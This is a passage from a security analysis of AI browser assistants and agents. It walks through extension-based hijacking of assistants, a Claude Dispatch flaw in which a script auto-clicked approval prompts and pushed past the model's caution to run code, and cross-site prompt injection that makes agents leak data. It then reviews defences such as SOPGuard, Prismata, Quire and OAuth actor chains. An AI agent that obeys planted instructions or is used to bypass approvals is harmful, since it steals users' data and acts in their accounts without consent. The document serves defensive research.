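All these attacks require the victim to have a hostile extension installed. One can object that the mistake was installing the extension, and that the AI adds little risk because the browser is already compromised. An extension with permission to change every page can read the user's mail, copy what they type, and act in their signed-in accounts without an assistant's help.

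Weizman accepts part of this objection, calling a malicious extension "already a serious compromise", but replies that permission to interact with a website should not bring further powers with it. The objection therefore has to be tested for each product by asking what the extension could do through the assistant that it couldn't do alone. This test is the second clause of Rajani and colleagues' definition, extended to cover reading files or mail as well as writing.

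The objection fails for both Chrome and Comet, because permission to change pages and network traffic does not include access to the files on a computer, which the extension read through the assistant. The extension also gained access to the camera and microphone in Chrome and to the browsing history in Comet. A user who installed what looked like an ad blocker had approved none of this. Without the assistant, an attacker would have needed a separate flaw in the browser to reach the files.

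The objection is much stronger for Edge and Opera Neon, where Forever Security demonstrated control of the agent but no access to files, camera, history or screenshots. If the extension can already change pages on every site, it can do most of what the agent could do on those sites directly. The agent would mainly make the attack easier to carry out, since a one-sentence instruction can replace code written separately for each site. It may also make the attack harder to investigate, because the assistant's history would show what looks like a request from the user.

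The objection is weaker if the extension has permission for only a few sites. An extension that can change the assistant's page but not the user's webmail could still reach the mail through the agent. Chromium browsers let developers limit an extension to named sites, but that limit loses much of its value if one of those sites belongs to an assistant that can visit any other site.

**Claude in Chrome.** The answer differs by finding. For BragJack, it is the same as for Edge and Opera Neon. In Manifold's case, The Hacker News counts a user as exposed if they run any other extension with access to claude.ai. An extension with permission for only that site could therefore gain access to Gmail, Google Docs and the calendar, so the objection fails if the extension had no access to those services itself. It fails most clearly for ClaudeBleed, where an extension with no special permissions, which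 could do almost nothing to web pages, could direct one that worked in the user's accounts.

The official severity scores fit this reading reasonably well. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the Chrome flaw, which exposed files and sensors, at 8.8. The Edge flaw, which exposed only the agent, received 4.2. Two scores are not much evidence, and Comet, which would have been the most useful comparison, has none. A flaw with the lower score can still be serious for someone whose agent can send email or make purchases without asking, because whoever controls the agent can do anything the user has allowed it to do.

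Many users installed their extensions before their browser had an assistant, so they did not grant permissions with the assistant in mind, as the objection assumes. Varonis dates the first browser built around a language model to July 2025. Before then, an extension that could change pages on gemini.google.com could interfere with a chatbot's website. After Google put the same site in a privileged panel, the same permission let the extension reach local files until the January fix, without the extension requesting or the user approving anything new. The effect is even larger if the assistant's site can pass orders to a program outside the browser, as with Claude Dispatch.

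## Claude Dispatch: a web session that could command a desktop agent

Dispatch is a feature of Anthropic's Claude that lets people send tasks from a phone to their own computer. The tasks run in Claude Desktop, an app in which an AI agent can change files and run commands. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list its launch on 17 March as a research preview on two paid plans. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* gives examples such as preparing a morning briefing while the user is on a train, or changing and testing a program's code.

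The user describes the result they want in one continuous conversation. According to Anthropic's Dispatch documentation, an agent divides the work into tasks, runs each in a separate session and shows the results when the tasks finish, so the user does not watch each step. The computer must be awake with Claude Desktop open.

Anthropic warns on the feature's help page, *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, that "instructions from your phone can trigger real actions on your computer". It advises users to turn Dispatch on only if they trust every app and service in the chain. The requirements name two apps, one on the phone and one on the computer, so a careful reader would probably have considered those and not their web browser.

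### An ordinary session on the website

On 4 November 2026, Weizman reported that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai. The connection worked even though the website showed no link to the feature, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). A browser extension that could control claude.ai could therefore send messages to the desktop agent, which received them as the user's own. Weizman named the attack ThisBash.

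Several conditions must hold at once. The user must have Dispatch turned on and be signed in to both claude.ai and Claude Desktop. The computer must be awake with the app open, and the browser must have an extension that can run scripts on claude.ai. The extension could be malicious from the start, or it could be a legitimate one that later received a compromised update or has a security flaw that lets someone else control it.

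Most people don't meet these conditions. For those who do, the consequences are worse than in the browser cases, because an extension normally can't start programs on the computer. For the same reason, the objection that a user with a hostile extension is already fully compromised fails here.

### How the extension's request became the user's

The extension's identity disappeared at the first step, and nothing further along the path could recover it:

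| Step | Evidence available there | Who appeared to be asking |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | The user had given the extension access to claude.ai | The extension, within its permissions |
| claude.ai page | Text and clicks in the page | The user |
| Anthropic's servers | A valid signed-in session | The account's owner |
| Claude Desktop | A message in the owner's Dispatch conversation | The user |
| Operating system | The computer account running Claude Desktop | The person logged in to the computer |

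The browser applied its rules correctly, since the user had approved the extension's access to the site. The operating system did not block the request either, because it checks only which account a program runs under.

Anthropic's servers were better placed to check where a command came from. *Remote Control*, Anthropic's documentation for a related feature, describes servers that route messages between a web page or phone and a session on the user's machine, and Dispatch presumably works similarly. While routing a message, Anthropic could identify the account and could, in principle, have distinguished the website from the phone app. But any valid session on the account could run commands, including one the user had opened to hold a conversation, apparently without the user ever approving the browser as a source of commands.

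Claude Desktop was the confused deputy because it used its authority over the computer on the extension's behalf. As in the browser cases, defences against prompt injection do not address this, because the instructions arrived in the user's own conversation rather than in an email or web page that Claude was reading.

### Why the approval prompts did not help

When a Dispatch task needs permission to run a command or to write a file outside its workspace, the app forwards a prompt to the user. Anthropic says that if nobody answers within ten minutes, the app denies the request and the task continues without that action. This is a sensible default for a user who has put their phone away.

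In Weizman's test, however, the prompts appeared in the claude.ai page, and the extension's script clicked "Allow". The ten-minute limit made no difference because the script always answered. Anything able to operate the page could click the button, so a click was not proof that the user had approved.

Claude's own caution was a second check, but the script overcame it by prompt forcing. One check was ordinary code and the other was a model's judgement, but both relied on answers from whoever controlled the page, so they were not independent. A third check that relied on the same answers would have been no more effective.

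Approval prompts are more useful when a model has made a mistake or followed instructions in a stranger's text. In those cases the model makes the request and the person answers it, so the answer shows whether the person consents. With Dispatch, the request and the answer came from the same source, so an approval was not evidence of consent.

Moving the prompt to another screen would restore that separation but would not guarantee an informed answer. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* advises users to watch for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files they did not mention, rather than expect to validate every command. This advice is realistic but hard to follow from a phone that mostly shows finished results.

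### What the researchers demonstrated

The test used one computer, which ran both the browser and Claude Desktop. After four messages and the automated clicks, Claude installed a package that opened the Calculator app. This showed that an extension could cause software to run outside the browser without exploiting a browser flaw and with nobody at the keyboard. The researchers say the same step could have stolen files or installed a backdoor, depending on Claude's permissions on the computer. That seems a safe inference, since the test had already run code they chose.

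The researchers described reaching a second machine but did not test it. Dispatch connects devices on the same account, so an extension in a home browser could reach Claude Desktop on a work laptop. The Hacker News reports that the researchers have seen personal accounts with cross-device Dispatch enabled on their customers' work computers. This shows that the arrangement exists, but not how common it is. The scenario is still plausible because Dispatch is meant for directing a computer from another device. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* advises people who want to keep work and home separate to use a different account for each, which would break this link.

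Weizman also says that extensions can carry out the same attack through two related features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, but the published account includes no test of either. Anthropic's documentation confirms that both features are designed to let a web session direct work on the user's machine. Remote Control accepts messages from a terminal, browser or phone interchangeably, and people can steer a Cowork session from the web after starting it on the desktop. The documentation does not establish what an extension could achieve through either feature.

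Limits on both features affect how serious such an attack would be. Remote Control is active only after the user starts it, unless automatic connection is on. On personal plans, new Cowork tasks have run on Anthropic's servers since 6 October. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, these tasks reach local files only through the desktop app and only in folders the user has connected, and each local tool call has to pass a check against the user's permissions. That check can limit the damage, but it does not identify the requester, so a forged request would presumably pass if the user could have made the same one.

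### From the May report to December

The researchers reported the flaw to Anthropic on 14 May, about eight weeks after Dispatch launched. By their account, Anthropic accepted the report as valid on 19 May but closed it as a duplicate because its own staff had already found the problem. This suggests that the two groups found it independently.

The researchers say Anthropic told them on 13 October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. They published on 4 November, nearly six months after reporting the flaw, and wrote that it was still exploitable. They reported no attacks on real users.

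Anthropic's public documents do not reflect the planned retirement. According to the help page, Dispatch is closed to new users, but existing users on some plans can continue for now. The release notes up to 12 November list no retirement, and on 2 December the Dispatch documentation still explained how to start a task. None of these documents mentions the flaw. Dispatch therefore seems to have remained available past its target retirement date, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has since closed the route from the website. The researchers advise people who don't need cross-device Dispatch to turn it off, and others to review which devices they have paired.

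### When a session is evidence

Weizman draws a general principle from the finding: being signed in to a website "is not, by itself, evidence that the user authorized a command". Taken literally, this goes too far, because webmail services send messages and online shops take orders based on a signed-in session, and the person who signed in usually did request them.

How much a session proves depends on who else might have made the request. Let E be a piece of evidence, such as a valid session. It favours the user over another possible requester to the extent that the ratio

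P(E | the user asked) / P(E | the other party asked)

is greater than 1. If the other party is a stranger who can't sign in to the account, a valid session makes the ratio very high. If the other party is an extension already working inside the session, both probabilities are close to 1. So is the ratio, and the session gives no information about which of them asked. The same applies to a click in a page that the extension controls. Weizman's principle is therefore correct for the case that prompted it, though not for sessions in general.

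A request that can do more harm should need better evidence behind it. A shop faces the same problem and may accept the risk, but a person who lets an extension change the shop's website exposes only their account there. Letting an extension change claude.ai exposes the person's whole computer, which they have no reason to expect.

Remote Control can connect automatically whenever a programming session starts. Anthropic says in its documentation that this "grants no one else access" because the session appears only in the user's own account. That is true of people with other accounts, but an extension acts inside the user's account.

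The same documentation describes an optional setting, Trusted Devices, that requires a known device and a recent sign-in, "not just a signed-in account". Anthropic introduced it on 25 June for company plans and now offers it to individuals too, though it is off by default. Each browser, phone or desktop app enrols its own credential shortly after a full sign-in. The sign-in must be no more than 18 hours old, and the user can renew it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a passkey. The setting covers Remote Control and computer access in Cowork, though Anthropic does not mention Dispatch by name.

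A requirement like this could block a home browser the user never enrolled. It provides weaker evidence about an enrolled browser, because the credential identifies the browser, not the code running in it. A fingerprint that renews a sign-in shows the owner was present that day, but it doesn't show they wrote the latest message.

### Better evidence for a single command

Kasselman, Fett and Skokan address a similar problem for internet standards in *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows*. They consider cases where a person uses one device to authorise another, for instance by scanning a code on a television with a phone. The channel between the devices is unauthenticated, so the person's judgement is the only protection against a misleading request. They recommend checking, where possible, that the two devices are close together.

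A proximity check would not help much with Dispatch. People use Dispatch to direct a computer from far away, so the check would often block the real user. In the demonstration, the check would have passed anyway, because the browser and the agent were on the same machine.

A confirmation of the particular action, on a screen that the requester cannot operate, would be better evidence. The phone app is a natural place for it, since an extension in a desktop browser can't click there. The app could show the command and the computer it would run on, and the user would approve that command alone with a fingerprint. A signed delegation record could carry the approval to Claude Desktop, which would check it before acting. An extension could still request an action but could not approve it.

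During a Remote Control session, Anthropic already shows prompts about paying for extra usage only where the session is running, not on remote devices. If the session is in a terminal and nobody there answers in time, Claude Code does not send the request. Installing software seems to deserve at least as much care as a usage charge.

Separate confirmation interrupts the user. Anthropic lets company administrators require a fresh approval for every tool call that needs permission, but a long task could then produce so many prompts that people stop reading them. A reasonable compromise would be to require confirmation on a separate screen for actions such as installing software, and confine routine work to folders the user connected in advance. A forged request could still damage files in those folders, so the user would have to choose them with that risk in mind.

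## AI browsers and the rule that keeps websites apart

The attacks on Dispatch and the browser assistants needed a hostile extension. A hostile website can normally do much less, because browsers keep sites apart. But an AI agent that reads one site and acts on another can carry data and requests between them without anything extra being installed.

### The same-origin policy

Under the same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995, a script from one website may not read another site's data. The origin of a page w combines three parts of its address:

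o(w) = (scheme, host, port).

A page's origin consists of its scheme, host and port. The scheme is the protocol, such as http or https, the host is the site's name, and the port is a number that directs the connection to a particular service. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the browser gives a script the origin of the page it runs in, and lets the script read another page's data only if the two origins match exactly. Even the http and https versions of one page have different origins.

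The policy also applies inside a page. Many pages contain an iframe, a frame that displays another page, such as an advertisement. If the two pages have different origins, neither can read the other unless the other explicitly allows it. A person can still copy text from one tab to another, because the policy restricts only automated transfers.

### Cross-site request forgery and its defences

The policy limits what a site can read, but a page can still make the browser send requests to other sites, for example by submitting a form. This is dangerous because of cookies, the small pieces of data a site uses to recognise a signed-in user. Browsers traditionally attached a site's cookies to every request to that site, whichever page caused it.

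Cross-site request forgery, which can make the browser a confused deputy against local servers, uses these cookies to attack websites. A hostile page can use them to change something in the user's account on another site, such as the contact address. The change takes effect even though the page can't read the reply. The cookies are the browser's ambient authority. The receiving site identifies the user's browser as its immediate caller but can't tell which site started the request. This is Close's problem with three principals. Web developers now have three main defences, each giving the server some evidence of where a request started.

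A website can check the Origin header, as local MCP servers do, and refuse requests from other sites to change anything. Browsers omit the header from some requests, such as ordinary link clicks, so a server should not let those requests make changes.

**Cookie restrictions.** A site can tell the browser to withhold its cookies when a request comes from a different site. A forged request then arrives without the cookies that show the user is signed in. A looser setting still sends the cookies when someone follows a link from another site, so they stay signed in.

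An **anti-forgery token** is an unguessable value that the server puts in each form, and the server rejects submissions without it. A hostile site can imitate the form, but the same-origin policy prevents it from reading the value. The token therefore shows that whoever prepared the request could read the site's own page.

These defences check which site content comes from, not who wrote it, so a stranger's review on a shopping page has the shop's origin. That did little harm while the review was only text, because text can't submit a form.

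### How an agent removes the record

Suppose a person asks a browser's AI agent to summarise a forum thread, and the model takes one post as an instruction to change the recovery address on the person's email account. The model runs on the provider's servers and chooses the next actions. The browser then opens the email site and fills in the site's own settings form.

| Evidence at the email site | Forged request from the forum page | The same change made by the agent |
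|---|---|---|
| Origin header | Names the forum | Names the email site |
| Restricted cookies | Missing | Attached |
| Anti-forgery token | Missing | Present |

Everything in the last column is accurate. The request did come from the email site's page, with the user's cookies and a genuine token. The forum did nothing more after its text entered the model, so the email site receives the same request the user would have sent.

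The agent can also carry data the other way. If it reads a private email and then writes the contents into a forum post, the forum gets data that the same-origin policy was meant to keep from it, even though no script has crossed an origin boundary.

### The University of Washington study

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products in late January and early February 2026: Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity's Comet. They presented the results at a workshop in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April.

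The researchers' test pages gave facts about a fictional Alice. One page said she liked cats, and a frame inside it, from another domain, said she liked horses. The researchers asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. Other pages tested open tabs, hidden text, password fields and the agent's memory of earlier chats.

The researchers recorded a behaviour if they saw it once, and retried failed requests at least three times in new chats. A "yes" in their results is therefore more reliable than a "no", which may mean only that the model declined to do something the software allows.

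| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Types into pages for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

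The first four products could read across origins and act on pages, so a site that successfully injected a prompt could use the agent to take another site's data or forge the user's actions there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the same-origin policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

They demonstrated data theft only on Atlas. In one version, a page obtained the contents of a frame inside it, and in the other, the frame obtained the contents of the surrounding page, as a malicious advertisement might. The second is more realistic because sensitive sites often refuse to appear in other sites' frames but may carry advertisements themselves.

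The evidence for the other three, Gemini, Claude and Comet, is weaker. All three refused to follow a page's instructions even when the user told them to, and the researchers did not look for a more sophisticated injection. The researchers did get Claude to alter a page at the request of a frame from another site, but only after the user confirmed it. They had turned on Claude's "Act without asking" setting, so their results do not describe its most cautious mode.

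Firefox's design was the most restrictive. Its model received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. Copilot could read any open tab but could not type into a page, so it had no direct way to pass on what it had read. Claude in Chrome, an extension with access to every site, could run its own code in any page. Both Claude in Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could read passwords that the screen showed as dots.

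Data also moved between sites through the agent's memory. Near the end of the experiments, Comet listed seven animals that Alice liked, which it had gathered from earlier chats and pages. In the same way, an agent could repeat a false bank phone number from a fraudulent site after losing track of where the number came from, even without a prompt injection.

The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers called thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic and Mozilla had not replied by publication. The paper lists Perplexity as not having replied either, but according to the University of Washington's later account, Perplexity declined the report. Gifts from Microsoft helped fund the study, and Edge was one of the more restricted products,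 but the researchers published their test pages, so others can check the results.

OpenAI's objection was partly fair, since the Atlas demonstration used a simplified injection. Wang and colleagues supplied stronger evidence in June. In their tests, an agent handled private information on one site, then did an ordinary task on a second site where an attacker had planted text. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted data into the second site. Their published counts add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs for Atlas, 92 in 150 for Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100 in 150 for Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the sites were synthetic and the number of runs per pair of sites was small, but the leak rates are high enough to take seriously.

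AI browsers can also leak private data without an attacker. Researchers asked BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, to summarise a page and put the summary in a text box on that page. The page contained a frame from another site, and the agent copied the frame's private data into the box every time. No such leaks occurred when the agent visited the two sites separately and neither contained planted text.

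### What has changed since the tests

OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working, less than a year after its launch. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, Atlas's functions moved to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension.

The ChatGPT desktop app has its own browser, where the user may have to sign in to each site again. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* also describes tools that websites can offer to the agent. Each tool works only on the page that provides it, and if a tool requests information from outside that page, ChatGPT asks the user to verify the request. These limits apply the idea behind the same-origin policy to the agent.

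The Chrome extension for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is riskier because it uses accounts the user is already signed in to. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lists permission to read and change data on all websites, much like the access that concerned the researchers in Claude's case. By default, Codex asks before using each new site, but the user can turn this off.

Anthropic has moved away from a fixed list of sites. In Claude's older side panel, the user can approve a plan that names the websites Claude will use, and Claude must ask before going beyond it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that the newer panel, already standard on some subscriptions, has no such plan. By default, Claude reviews each action for safety and asks the user only when it thinks it needs to. This interrupts the user less, but a model that has already read the pages now makes a decision that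 the user used to make at the start.

Google has made auto browse, the Chrome agent feature that arrived during the Washington tests, available to more people. It reached paying Android subscribers in the United States in August (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*) and was available to subscribers in India by October (Kanchwala, 2026, *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*).

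### Limiting which sites an agent may combine

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to AI agents. The strictest version would give each site a separate agent that shares nothing with the others, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner list this kind of isolation among their proposals. It would stop the forum post from reaching the email account, but it would also prevent an agent from comparing prices at two shops or copying a flight from an email into a calendar on another site. Tasks like these are a large part of an agent's appeal.

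Google's design for Chrome is less strict and limits the agent to a set of sites for each task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate component that does not see web content decides which sites are relevant to the task. An agent could therefore collect ingredients from a recipe site and fill a cart at a grocery site, but could not open the user's email during that task.

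The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act, which may explain why Gemini still read frames from other sites in the Washington tests. The full design would hide frames from unrelated sites, which could leave gaps in a summary if the component hid relevant frames by mistake. Open-ended research would also be harder, because the agent often can't identify the sites it needs until it has read the first few, and each new one requires approval. Chrome also limits model-generated web addresses to known public ones, so the agent presumably couldn't construct a link to a private document.

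Roesner and Kohlbrenner question how Chrome determines relevance and whether hostile input could affect the decision. A correct decision also leaves a gap, because the lists permit data to travel along any pair in

readable sites × writable sites.

If someone wants advice on a forum about a charge on their bank statement, the bank's site and the forum are both relevant, so the lists alone would not stop the agent from posting the whole statement to the forum.

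**Labels on data.** Wang and colleagues' system, SOPGuard, tracks individual pieces of data instead. It records the origin of everything the agent reads and passes these labels on to summaries and other text the agent derives from it. Let O_x be the set of origins behind a text x. The agent may write x into page w without asking only if

O_x ⊆ {o(w)}.

Otherwise, the user sees which sites are involved and approves or denies the transfer. In the main tests, this eliminated the leaks from BrowserOS, increased running time by about 2% to 6%, and caused no measurable loss of ability.

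The model itself has to infer which earlier data a new text depends on. Labelling each text with every site the agent had visited would be safer but would cause constant false alarms. With the two stronger models tested, the inferred labels scored at least 0.955 out of 1 for overlap with human judgements. Planted text designed to confuse the labelling raised the leak rate only slightly, though the researchers accept that better attacks may exist.

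SOPGuard does not forbid any task outright, but it makes unattended work across sites impractical. An agent copying a hundred orders from a shop into an accounting site could need approval repeatedly, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that people stop paying attention to frequent prompts.

It also protects better against data theft than against forged actions. The published design checks text that the agent enters into a page. If a forum post leads the agent to click "delete" on another site, none of the forum's text goes there, so the labels don't show that the post influenced the click. Rajani and colleagues' system missed implicit influence for the same reason, because it tracked only explicit influence.

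**Limits within a page.** Neither approach separates a stranger's review from the shop that displays it, since both have the same origin. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) restricts what an agent can see and click according to the task. The system judges each button by its own text and the page structure that leads to it, so a review elsewhere on the page can't affect the decision. In the main tests, attack success fell from 85.5% to 0.7%, while ordinary task completion fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. Reviews that the task requires become read-only, so an agent asked to reply to customers' reviews probably couldn't. A fake review could still mislead an agent choosing a product.

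**Separate sign-ins.** A browser that starts without the user's cookies, like the one in ChatGPT's desktop app, reduces the agent's authority without tracing any text. Until the user signs in to their email account there, the forum post can't change it, but the agent can't do anything useful in it either. If the user signs in to both sites for one task, the agent can again carry a request from one to the other, and the second site still can't detect that the first was involved.

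## Carrying the requester's identity from hop to hop

The second site could take the first into account if every program along the way passed on a record of who had called it. Two groups of researchers built such systems for Android phones in 2011. Android gives each app its own permissions, whereas most desktop programs share the permissions of the person who runs them. An Android app without permission to use the camera can't open it directly, but it can send a message to an app that has permission.

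### How Android apps borrowed permissions

*Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) studied this form of the confused deputy problem. One of its cases was Settings, the phone's control panel. When the user pressed the Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS button, Settings sent a message to a background component, which switched that feature on or off. The component accepted the same message from any other app, even one with no permissions, and treated it as proof that the user had pressed a button, much as Claude's Chrome extension later treated simulated clicks.

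The researchers surveyed 872 apps and found that 320 of them (37%) held permissions and had an unprotected background component that other apps could call. Such an app is at risk but not necessarily vulnerable, because the component may do nothing sensitive. To find actual flaws, they looked more closely at the 16 apps that came with every Android 2.2 phone. Eleven were at risk, and the researchers built working attacks on five of them, using 15 flaws. The Android team confirmed and fixed several of these flaws. The researchers' search tool couldn't follow every path through an app's code, so it probably missed some others.

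Developers rarely guarded against this. In a random sample of 50 apps with public components, only one checked its caller's permissions to protect a background component. Felt and colleagues were not surprised, because the flaw harms the user rather than the app that contains it. They therefore wanted a defence that did not depend on the deputy's developer.

### Reducing a deputy to its caller's permissions

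Their defence, IPC inspection, is part of the operating system. (IPC is inter-process communication, the messages that programs send one another.) When a requester R sends a message to a deputy D, the system reduces D's permissions to those that both apps hold:

P_new(D) = P_old(D) ∩ P_old(R).

R keeps its own permissions. If an app with fewer permissions called R earlier, R's permissions have already been reduced, so the reduction carries along the chain without anyone having to list the apps in it.

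This could disrupt an app that the user has open, so the system normally starts a separate copy of the app to handle the message. Some apps, such as a music player, can run only one copy, and they lose permissions with each message from an app with fewer permissions until they close. To avoid this, an app can refuse messages from callers that lack the permissions it needs.

IPC inspection stopped all the attacks that Felt and colleagues had built, but it also encouraged honest apps to request more permissions. Beer Cloud, which finds bars that serve a particular beer, relied on a separate barcode app to scan bottles. Beer Cloud would have needed camera permission, though only the barcode app would use the camera. ScrobbleDroid, which publishes the songs a person plays, would have needed four more permissions to contact the music player, and the player's playback service did not use all of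 them. The researchers suggested that Android could instead ask the user for temporary approval when a deputy lacked a permission because its caller did not have it.

The researchers also checked 20 random apps and found that 11 either deliberately offered services to other apps or used such services, so the developers of those 11 might have had to make small changes. They argued that the slowdown and extra memory use would be small, but they did not measure the slowdown.

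IPC inspection makes an exception for replies. An app that requests data from a less privileged app keeps all its permissions after receiving the reply. Without this exception, the Beer Cloud app would lose its location permission when it received a barcode from a barcode app that lacks that permission. The researchers acknowledged that a malicious reply could mislead the requesting app, but considered such attacks uncommon.

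An AI agent usually receives a stranger's text as the reply to its own request, such as a request to read a letter or a web page. Applying the reduction to replies would leave the agent with only the permissions that the stranger also holds. Usually there would be none, so the agent could do nothing further with what it had read.

IPC inspection would also have no effect between a desktop assistant and an ordinary local server. Both normally run with the user's full permissions, so intersecting their permissions would remove none.

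### Passing on the chain of callers

Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues, in *Quire* (2011), kept the list of callers and let the program that guards the resource decide. If app A calls B and B calls C, then C receives a record that B is calling on behalf of A. Suppose an app without location permission asks a mapping app for help, and the mapping app asks the phone's location service. The service sees both callers and allows the request only if

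action ∈ P(p) for every app p in the chain.

It refuses here because the app that started the chain has no right to the location. This works even if the mapping app's developer didn't foresee the problem.

Unlike IPC inspection, Quire lets a deputy opt out of the restriction. The mapping app can drop its caller from the chain and make the request in its own name, perhaps to offer something harmless, such as the name of the country the phone is in. This serves the same purpose as endorsement in Rajani and colleagues' system and also depends on the developer's judgement. Felt and colleagues objected that Quire does not force developers to comply.

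The operating system identifies the immediate caller, and an app can't fake that identity. Each app passes along the earlier names as ordinary text, which it could alter. Dietz and colleagues reasoned that an app has no motive to add false names, since a longer chain can only reduce its permissions. That reasoning holds for access decisions but not for investigations, because a dishonest app could add the name of an innocent app that holds the same permissions. It would lose no permissions, and the log would point to the wrong party.

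Quire also provides signed statements for cases that need stronger proof. Each app shares a secret key with a service in the operating system and uses the key to compute a short code for a message. Another app can ask the service to verify who wrote the message and that nobody has changed it. In one demonstration, a shopping app signed a purchase order, and a payment app showed the user the price and the shopping app's name. The operating system then sent the order to the payment company with the names of both apps. The company could verify that the order was unaltered and that the payment app had approved it. It could only infer that the user had consented, because it had to trust that the payment app had asked.

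The researchers measured the delays on a Nexus One, a phone with a 1 GHz processor:

| Operation | Added time |
|---|---|
| Tracking one call between apps | About 70 microseconds, or 21% for a call that does no work |
| Tracking a chain of ten apps | About 1 millisecond |
| Signing a statement | 20 microseconds, plus 15 per kilobyte |
| Verifying a statement | 556 microseconds, plus 96 per kilobyte |
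| Calling a remote server | About 6 milliseconds on average |

Users would not notice these delays, especially during a tool call that already waits for a language model. Adoption is the harder problem, because the prototype needed changes to Android and developers had to mark the functions for which they wanted tracking.

The chain also has to cover every route between programs. *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* points out that apps can bypass checks in Android's message system by talking over a local network connection, so it also calls for protection in the kernel, the core of the operating system. MCP clients use the same kind of connection to reach local HTTP servers.

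### Impersonation and delegation online

A web service can't ask the user's operating system which program called which, so that record has to travel with the credential. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two ways for a program to act for a user. In impersonation, the program receives a token that identifies only the user, so the service can't tell the program from the user. In delegation, the token identifies the user as its subject and the program as its actor. Either kind of token can have the same limits on what its holder may do.

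To exchange tokens, a program presents one to an authorization server and asks for another to use at the next service. It must supply a subject token, which identifies the party it is acting for, and may also supply an actor token, which identifies the acting party. If it supplies only a subject token, the result can only be impersonation. If it supplies both, the authorization server may issue a token that names both parties, depending on its policy.

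In the earlier invoice example, a person asks an assistant to summarise invoices. The assistant calls a finance agent, which calls a payment service.

1. The assistant presents the person's token as the subject and its own as the actor. The authorization server issues a token for the finance agent.
2. The finance agent presents that token as the subject and its own as the actor. The authorization server issues a token for the payment service and moves the assistant's name inside the new actor field.

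| Field | Token for the finance agent | Token for the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Finance agent | Payment service |
| Subject | The person | The person |
| Current actor | The assistant | The finance agent |
| Earlier actor, nested inside | None | The assistant |

The payment service may base its decision on the person, the finance agent, and the token's other main fields, such as its scope and expiry time, but not on the assistant's name. The standard treats earlier actors as "informational only", so their names can help an investigator but can't affect access. Quire, by contrast, refuses a request if any app in the chain is unauthorised.

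The nested names also don't include any limits on access. Jones and colleagues reserve the actor field for identity and exclude details such as an expiry time or an audience. The payment service can therefore see that the assistant took part, but not that the person gave it read-only access. The standard suggests using scopes to limit abuse and allows a new token to be narrower than the old one, but it doesn't require this.

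An optional token field called "may_act" names a party allowed to act for the token's subject. The authorization server can use it to reject an agent that the person never approved, but the field does not limit what an approved agent can request.

The exchange also does not tie the tokens' lifetimes together. If the person cancels the task and revokes the assistant's token, the finance agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the designers have added a way to pass on the cancellation.

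### Stronger evidence about each step

The standard allows nested actors but gives few rules for maintaining the chain they form. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes such rules. A workflow would keep one identifier from start to finish, and an actor would join the chain when it used a token to act toward the next service, not when it only received one.

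The draft offers two levels of evidence. In a *declared* chain, the authorization server vouches for the sequence of actors. In a *verified* chain, each actor also signs its own step, and each new step builds on a cryptographic summary of the earlier ones. Either kind can show the next service the whole chain, a selected part of it, or only the current actor, for six combinations in all. Hiding names protects privacy, for instance in a confidential merger, but a service that bases access decisions on the path needs more than the current actor's identity.

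*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* explains why signatures on individual steps matter. The nested names have no separate protection, so a token could describe a sequence of delegations that never took place. Authorization servers normally sign the whole token, which prevents an outsider from editing it, but the signature proves only what the server asserted. A service in another organisation may need evidence from the agents themselves.

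Prasad and colleagues exclude the safety of a request's content from their scope, and warn that making the chain visible doesn't prevent its abuse. A finance agent that has accepted a stranger's instruction can still validly sign its step.

### Delegation designed for agents

Several proposals try to record what the user authorised as well as who acted. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Tobin South and colleagues argue that delegation to an agent should be authenticated, authorised and auditable. Their design builds on OAuth and uses separate tokens for the user's identity, the agent's identity and the delegation between them. It also translates permissions from ordinary language into access rules that a person can review.

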